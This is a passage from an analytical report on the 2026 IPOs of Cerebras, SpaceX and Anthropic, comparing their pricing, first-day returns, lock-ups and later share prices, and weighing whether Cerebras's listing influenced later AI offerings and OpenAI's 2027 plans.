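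Burke's doubts about the price have held up fairly well. In April he questioned a valuation of $23 billion, and on 30 November Cerebras had a market value of $24.2 billion. His case against the May prices therefore looks strong, but this does not show that $23 billion was too much, since the shares stayed slightly above the February price even at their low.

His description of Cerebras as a captive supplier to Abu Dhabi is less accurate than it was, because the company has signed agreements with Microsoft, Oracle and the two coding companies since the listing. But Cerebras has not yet shown that it can do without its largest customers. Feldman acknowledged in November that OpenAI accounted for a significant part of the order backlog, and the company still listed OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS among the few customers it depended on.

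Some critics also doubted that the wafer could run models as they grew larger, and Kansal raised the question again in June. By then Cerebras was running trials of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, and Artificial Analysis measured its speed at close to 1,000 tokens a second. Cerebras's machines can therefore run large models, but the cost of serving them to many users at once is still unknown.

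Burke worried most that Cerebras might fail to deliver computing capacity on the scale it had promised. Results so far have not supported that concern, with core revenue beating the company's forecast by 8% in the second quarter and 7% in the third. But to meet its contracts and reach $2.85 billion in 2027, Cerebras will need to average more than $700 million a quarter, three times its revenue in the summer of 2026.

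## The AI listings that followed

SpaceX and Anthropic both went public within about six months of Cerebras, and their IPOs together raised roughly $167 billion. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Cerebras's success in May probably had little effect on the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings. SpaceX sold its shares on almost exactly the terms journalists had reported in April, and Anthropic priced above its range while Cerebras shares were about 40% below their offer price.

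### From CoreWeave to Anthropic

The table lists the best-known AI companies to go public since March 2025. The companies above Cerebras listed before it. The amounts exclude over-allotments.

| First day of trading | Company | Business and exchange | Raised | Offer price | First-day return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | CoreWeave | AI cloud, Nasdaq | $1.5 billion | $40, below the range of $47 to $55 | 0% |
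| 5 December 2025 | Moore Threads | AI chips, Shanghai | $1.1 billion | 114.28 yuan, no public range | 425% |
| 17 December 2025 | MetaX | AI chips, Shanghai | $0.6 billion | 104.66 yuan, no public range | 693% |
| 2 January 2026 | Biren | AI chips, Hong Kong | $0.7 billion | HK$19.60, top of the range | 76% |
| 8 January 2026 | Iluvatar CoreX | AI chips, Hong Kong | $0.5 billion | HK$144.60, fixed in advance | 8% |
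| 8 January 2026 | Zhipu | AI models, Hong Kong | $0.6 billion | HK$116.20, fixed in advance | 13% |
| 9 January 2026 | MiniMax | AI models, Hong Kong | $0.6 billion | HK$165, top of the range | 109% |
| **14 May 2026** | **Cerebras** | **AI chips and cloud, Nasdaq** | **$5.6 billion** | **$185, above the first range of $115 to $125** | **68%** |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX | Rockets, satellites and AI, Nasdaq | $75.0 billion | $135, as expected | 19% |
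| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | AI models, Nasdaq | $81.3 billion | $83, above the range of $70 to $78 | 17% |

The six Chinese companies raised about $4 billion, less than Cerebras did alone. Four of them make AI chips, so investors in Shanghai and Hong Kong had bought shares in rivals of Nvidia months before Cerebras filed. Their purchases are only weak evidence of demand in New York. US export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, which protects Chinese chipmakers from competition at home, whereas Cerebras has to win customers who could buy from Nvidia. Companies in Shanghai also tend to set low offer prices, and crowds of individual investors compete for the shares, which explains much of the enormous gains there.

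CoreWeave's IPO sold poorly. The company cut both the price and the number of shares, and Nvidia, its main supplier, ordered $250 million of the stock. The shares ended their first day where they began, but more than quadrupled within three months. Cerebras's IPO sold very well, but its shares then went into a long decline. A company's reception on pricing day has therefore been a poor guide to its next six months, even among AI infrastructure companies. CoreWeave's shares remain volatile and fell 12% on 4 December 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

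### SpaceX

SpaceX sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each on 11 June, which valued it at $1.77 trillion, according to Reuters (2026). Renaissance Capital calculated in *SpaceX prices record-setting $75 billion IPO at $135, as expected* (2026) that the $75 billion raised was more than all the IPOs of 2024 and 2025 combined. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports that the banks then bought another 83.3 million shares, which brought the total to $85.7 billion.

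Reuters had reported SpaceX's $135 price a week before the sale. Cerebras raised its price as orders came in, so its offer price reflects demand in a way that SpaceX's does not. The order books allow a better comparison. SpaceX drew orders for more than three times the shares on offer, some from very large asset managers, according to ICTbusiness' *SpaceX Raises $75 Billion in IPO*. Cerebras had drawn orders for more than 20 times its supply, but they were worth perhaps $70 billion, compared with more than $225 billion for SpaceX. Investors in both probably asked for more shares than they wanted.

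Individual investors bought an unusually large part of the SpaceX offering. SpaceX and its banks first planned to sell them as much as 30% of the shares, according to KSL's *Retail investors build big dreams on small slices of SpaceX*. The company reportedly cut that to nearer 20% on the day of pricing, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX jumps 19% in debut, but hurdles lie ahead*. A 20% share was worth about $15 billion, more than twice what Cerebras raised in its entire IPO. In Britain, about 100,000 people bought £271 million of the shares, and those who applied for up to $2,700 got all they asked for, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*.

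It is hard to say how many of these buyers wanted AI. Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) counted SpaceX among three huge AI-related IPOs because it had bought xAI. xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value when the two merged. If the $75 billion is divided in the same proportion, investors paid about $15 billion for AI and $60 billion for rockets and satellites.

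SpaceX shares opened at $150 on 12 June and closed at $160.95. More than 510 million shares, worth about $84 billion, traded that day, according to Reuters' *SpaceX surges past $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut, closes in on Amazon*. By Ritter's measure, SpaceX left $14.4 billion on the table, nearly four times as much as Cerebras, although its first-day return was much smaller.

SpaceX's next two months looked a lot like Cerebras's. Its shares reached $225.64 on 16 June but closed at $131.11 on 16 July, according to Axios' *SpaceX falls under IPO price, as lockup expirations loom* (2026). The shares kept falling after they joined the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy. The Star's *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026) put the loss since then at about 13%. By early August the shares had traded as low as $104.83, according to FXEmpire.

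SpaceX released 911.5 million shares from lock-up on 6 August, more than it had sold in the IPO. This was about 7% of the company, based on the 13.1 billion shares implied by the valuation at the offer price, although Fortune (2026) put it at about 20%. The stock rose 6% that day. As with Cerebras, the stock's largest fall did not come when the most shares were released, probably because investors had known the date for weeks and had already sold. Releases continue until June 2027, when Musk becomes free to sell, and Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital called the series the longest he had seen, according to MoneyWeek's *SpaceX share price crashes back to earth following results*.

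On 30 November SpaceX closed at $137.92, 2% above its offer price. Reports of a merger with Tesla had helped raise the price (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement*). That gain could easily disappear, because the two companies have since ended the talks after failing to agree on value and terms (Betz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*).

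### Anthropic

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 on 18 November. It also agreed to sell $26 billion of shares privately at the same price to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The two sales totaled $107.3 billion.

News reports called Anthropic's IPO the largest ever, but this is true only by some measures. Its $81.3 billion exceeds SpaceX's initial $75 billion, but not the $85.7 billion that SpaceX had raised once its banks used their option. The $107.3 billion total exceeds both SpaceX figures only because it includes the $26 billion private sale. That sale is also weaker evidence of investors' appetite than the rest, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all sell chips or computing to AI developers and have commercial reasons to keep a large one well funded.

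Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the IPO shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That would be about $16 billion, slightly more than individuals put into SpaceX.

The buyers were paying for rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to the prospectus (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But Anthropic made a loss of $104 billion between January and September, and a single exceptional charge accounted for much of that.

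Reports of Anthropic's market value differ, as they did for Cerebras. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported a value of nearly $2.2 trillion at a share price of $122.14, which implies about 18 billion shares. With that many shares, Anthropic would have been worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, or 46 times its annualized first-half revenue. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) put the value after the first day at over $1.3 trillion, probably using a smaller share count, and noted that expectations had once reached $2 trillion. In October, the research firm New Constructs had argued that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

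Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just above $97. Investors who bought at the open lost 13% by the close, similar to the 11% first-day loss for buyers in Cerebras's opening auction. But Cerebras listed during a rally in chip shares, whereas US indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, largely because of worries about AI. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, and politicians who opposed data centres had just won seats in Congress. Anthropic's 17% gain over its IPO price was strong for such a day, although small for an IPO priced above its range.

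The next day, the Nasdaq Composite lost 1,261 points, about 5%, and Anthropic fell with it (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*). On 24 November, the shares dropped below their $83 IPO price for the first time. One analyst called this "the real price discovery", while analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). The shares touched $75.61 that day and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

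The recovery was just as quick. Anthropic closed at $106.45 on 30 November, a record at the time, according to 钛媒体's *美股收评*. It rose 8.3% to another record on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The next morning it fell from $124.17 to $114.44 within minutes of the opening, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported. It still ended the day up 4.1%, at about $126, if 新浪财经's *AI股集体下跌，为啥Anthropic还能逆势涨？* (2026) is right. An AI system wrote that article, but its figures agree with the other prices.

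| | Cerebras | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $185 | $135 | $83 |
| First trade | $350 (+89%) | $150 (+11%) | $111.50 (+34%) |
| First close | $311.07 (+68%) | $160.95 (+19%) | about $97 (+17%) |
| Low | about $90 on 6 November (−51%) | $104.83 by early August (−22%) | $75.61 on 24 November (−9%) |
| Latest price | $126.11 on 1 December (−32%) | $137.92 on 30 November (+2%) | about $126 on 4 December (+52%) |

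The company with the largest first-day gain has performed worst since. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic had traded for only 11 days when it reached $126. Cerebras and SpaceX were also well above their offer prices after 11 days of trading.

### OpenAI's plans for 2027

In June, Renaissance Capital still reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list in the autumn. OpenAI moved its target to 2027 in July and has kept to that. Sam Altman told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, and investors were selling AI shares that week.

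OpenAI's results may affect when it lists more than the state of the market does. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, and described a 2027 listing as possible. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) added that revenue had hardly changed in two months.

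SpaceX probably did not cause the delay, although its shares slipped below their offer price in the same month. OpenAI's finance chief had doubted in the spring that the company could be ready in 2026, before either SpaceX or Cerebras had sold a share. Cerebras is an even less likely cause, because its shares were recovering over the summer.

### Did Cerebras change anyone's plans?

SpaceX is the clearest comparison because its plans were public before Cerebras filed. It then listed in the month and raised the amount that reports had given in early April, at almost exactly the reported valuation. If the enthusiasm for Cerebras in May had persuaded SpaceX or its banks that investors would pay more, they would probably have raised the price or sold more shares, but they did neither.

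The two companies' lock-ups are similar. Cerebras tied some early releases to its quarterly results and one to a share price 33% above the offer price. SpaceX also tied its first large release to results, and would have freed up to 455.8 million more shares if the price had stayed at or above $175.50, 30% above its offer price. Other technology companies had used both kinds of condition years earlier, so the similarity more likely comes from bankers and lawyers working from the same precedents than from SpaceX copying Cerebras, which listed four weeks before it.

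Anthropic had more time to learn from Cerebras. In March it was considering an October listing, but it listed in mid-November, so Cerebras's good debut did not hurry it. Anthropic raised much more than the $60 billion that bankers had mentioned in the spring, but its revenue for the first half of the year was more than three times that of all of 2025, and that growth is enough to explain the larger offering.

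The most direct link between Cerebras and Anthropic is an early November newsletter in which The Information presented Cerebras's lock-ups as a lesson for Anthropic's employees, many of whom would soon have shares to sell. Staff who read it may have decided to sell sooner. But it is a journalist's advice, and not evidence that Anthropic or its banks designed the lock-up with Cerebras in mind.

Anthropic's pricing is harder to reconcile with the idea that Cerebras influenced demand for later AI listings. If a strong debut by one AI company makes investors more eager to buy the next, losses on it should make them less eager. Investors who bought Cerebras at $185 had lost about 41% by mid-November, and some of the same institutions must have been considering Anthropic's offering that week. Investors still paid more than the top of Anthropic's range. Either they thought Cerebras's troubles were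 specific to that company, or they saw owning a developer of AI models as a different bet from owning one of its possible suppliers. Both explanations imply that Cerebras was a poor proxy for AI listings in general.

Commentators seem to have agreed implicitly that Cerebras had not settled the question of demand for AI listings, since they were still looking for a test in November. Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described Anthropic as a widely accepted proxy for investment in AI. Constantin expected investors to watch it as a test of appetite for AI, and called it the first big company of its kind whose business was purely AI. Others had described Cerebras in nearly the same words in April.

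Cerebras's influence would be easiest to detect among similar companies, such as AI chip designers and AI cloud operators. No well-known company of this type appears to have said that Cerebras led it to bring forward or delay its IPO, though some may have reacted in private. The success of SpaceX and Anthropic adds little to the case that investors want hardware companies other than Nvidia, because selling AI chips is not the main business of either company.

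### Fifteen times the money

Anthropic's IPO was about 15 times the size of Cerebras's. If 300 institutions split Cerebras's $5.55 billion offering equally, each would pay $18.5 million, which a large fund can cover with spare cash. If individuals took a fifth of Anthropic's shares and the same 300 institutions split the rest, each institution would pay $217 million. Many would need to sell other investments first, or persuade their risk managers to accept a much larger bet on one company.

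So the Cerebras sale could not have shown in advance that offerings of this size would work, but the SpaceX and Anthropic sales did. In mid-May, The Next Web had expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to raise more than $150 billion together, and SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised more than that. SpaceX raised the full amount it sought at a valuation 42% above the one set by its merger with xAI. Anthropic sold its shares above its price range in one of the worst weeks of the year for US shares. On the narrow issue of whether investors would provide the money, the answer to the third question is yes.

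It is less clear whether the market has absorbed the shares, in the sense that buyers are content to hold them. SpaceX traded below its offer price for part of the summer and was only just above it at the end of November. Anthropic looks much better, but it has traded for less than a month, and the criterion was several months. SpaceX also sold only about 4% of the company and Anthropic about 5%, compared with 14% for Cerebras. A very large company can raise a record sum by selling a small stake, while nearly all its shares stay with people who cannot yet sell. Morningstar said the small number of tradable SpaceX shares supported the price, and its analysts valued the company at only $63 a share.

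The market has also faced an easier test than investors feared in April, when they were worried about three giant offerings within a few months. Only two have come, five months apart, and OpenAI's is not due until 2027.

### Money from other shares

If investors sold other AI shares to pay for SpaceX and Anthropic, the shares they sold should have fallen around the time of each offering with no other clear cause, while the new shares held up. Some of the selling would have come before the offering, since buyers need the cash when they receive their allotment.

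There was little sign of this in June. Cerebras fell sharply in the weeks around SpaceX's debut, and funds might well have sold it to buy SpaceX. But 每日经济新闻 reported that Intel jumped 11% to a record high in the week after SpaceX listed, which would be odd if investors had been short of cash for AI and chip shares generally. Cerebras had also begun to fall in May, on its second day of trading.

The evidence from November is more ambiguous. The main index of US chip shares lost 11.7% over the month, much of it before Anthropic's sale, while the S&P 500 fell 3.1%. In the week after the sale, the Nasdaq Composite gained 6.7%, its best week in seven months, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). A shortage of cash would produce selling before a huge offering and a rebound after it, but Nvidia's troubles can explain the pattern equally well. Its chief executive's departure hurt the sector in the middle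 of the month, and when he returned on 23 November, Nvidia shares rose 31% and the Nasdaq gained more than 6% in a day.

Anthropic's share price movements favour the second explanation. The shares fell with other AI shares on 20 November and rose with them on 27 and 30 November. Investors moving money out of chipmakers and into Anthropic would have pushed the two in opposite directions. When shares move together, investors are usually reacting to the same news.

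On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8%, AMD 8% and CoreWeave 12%, while Anthropic rose to its record. 新浪财经 read this as money leaving AI hardware for the companies that make models. That may be right about that day, but there were more specific reasons for these moves. Nvidia was reportedly about to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. OpenAI's weak sales threatened the suppliers that depend on its spending, and investors may have taken them as a sign that Anthropic was winning OpenAI's customers.

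Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Funds that copy the index will have to buy its shares and sell a little of everything else to pay for them, whatever investors think of the other companies. If Anthropic made up 2% of the index, for example, a $100 billion fund would sell $2 billion of its other holdings. Those sales would be spread over a hundred companies, so they are unlikely to cause a slump.

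The sums are also small beside ordinary swings in the market. SpaceX lost $210 billion in market value soon after trading opened on 5 August, according to 每日经济新闻, about twice what Anthropic raised from its public and private sales together. A drain of tens of billions of dollars would therefore be hard to pick out among the price changes that news about Nvidia or OpenAI caused in the same weeks. The comparison is inexact, because a few trades can reprice every share without an equal amount of money leaving the market.
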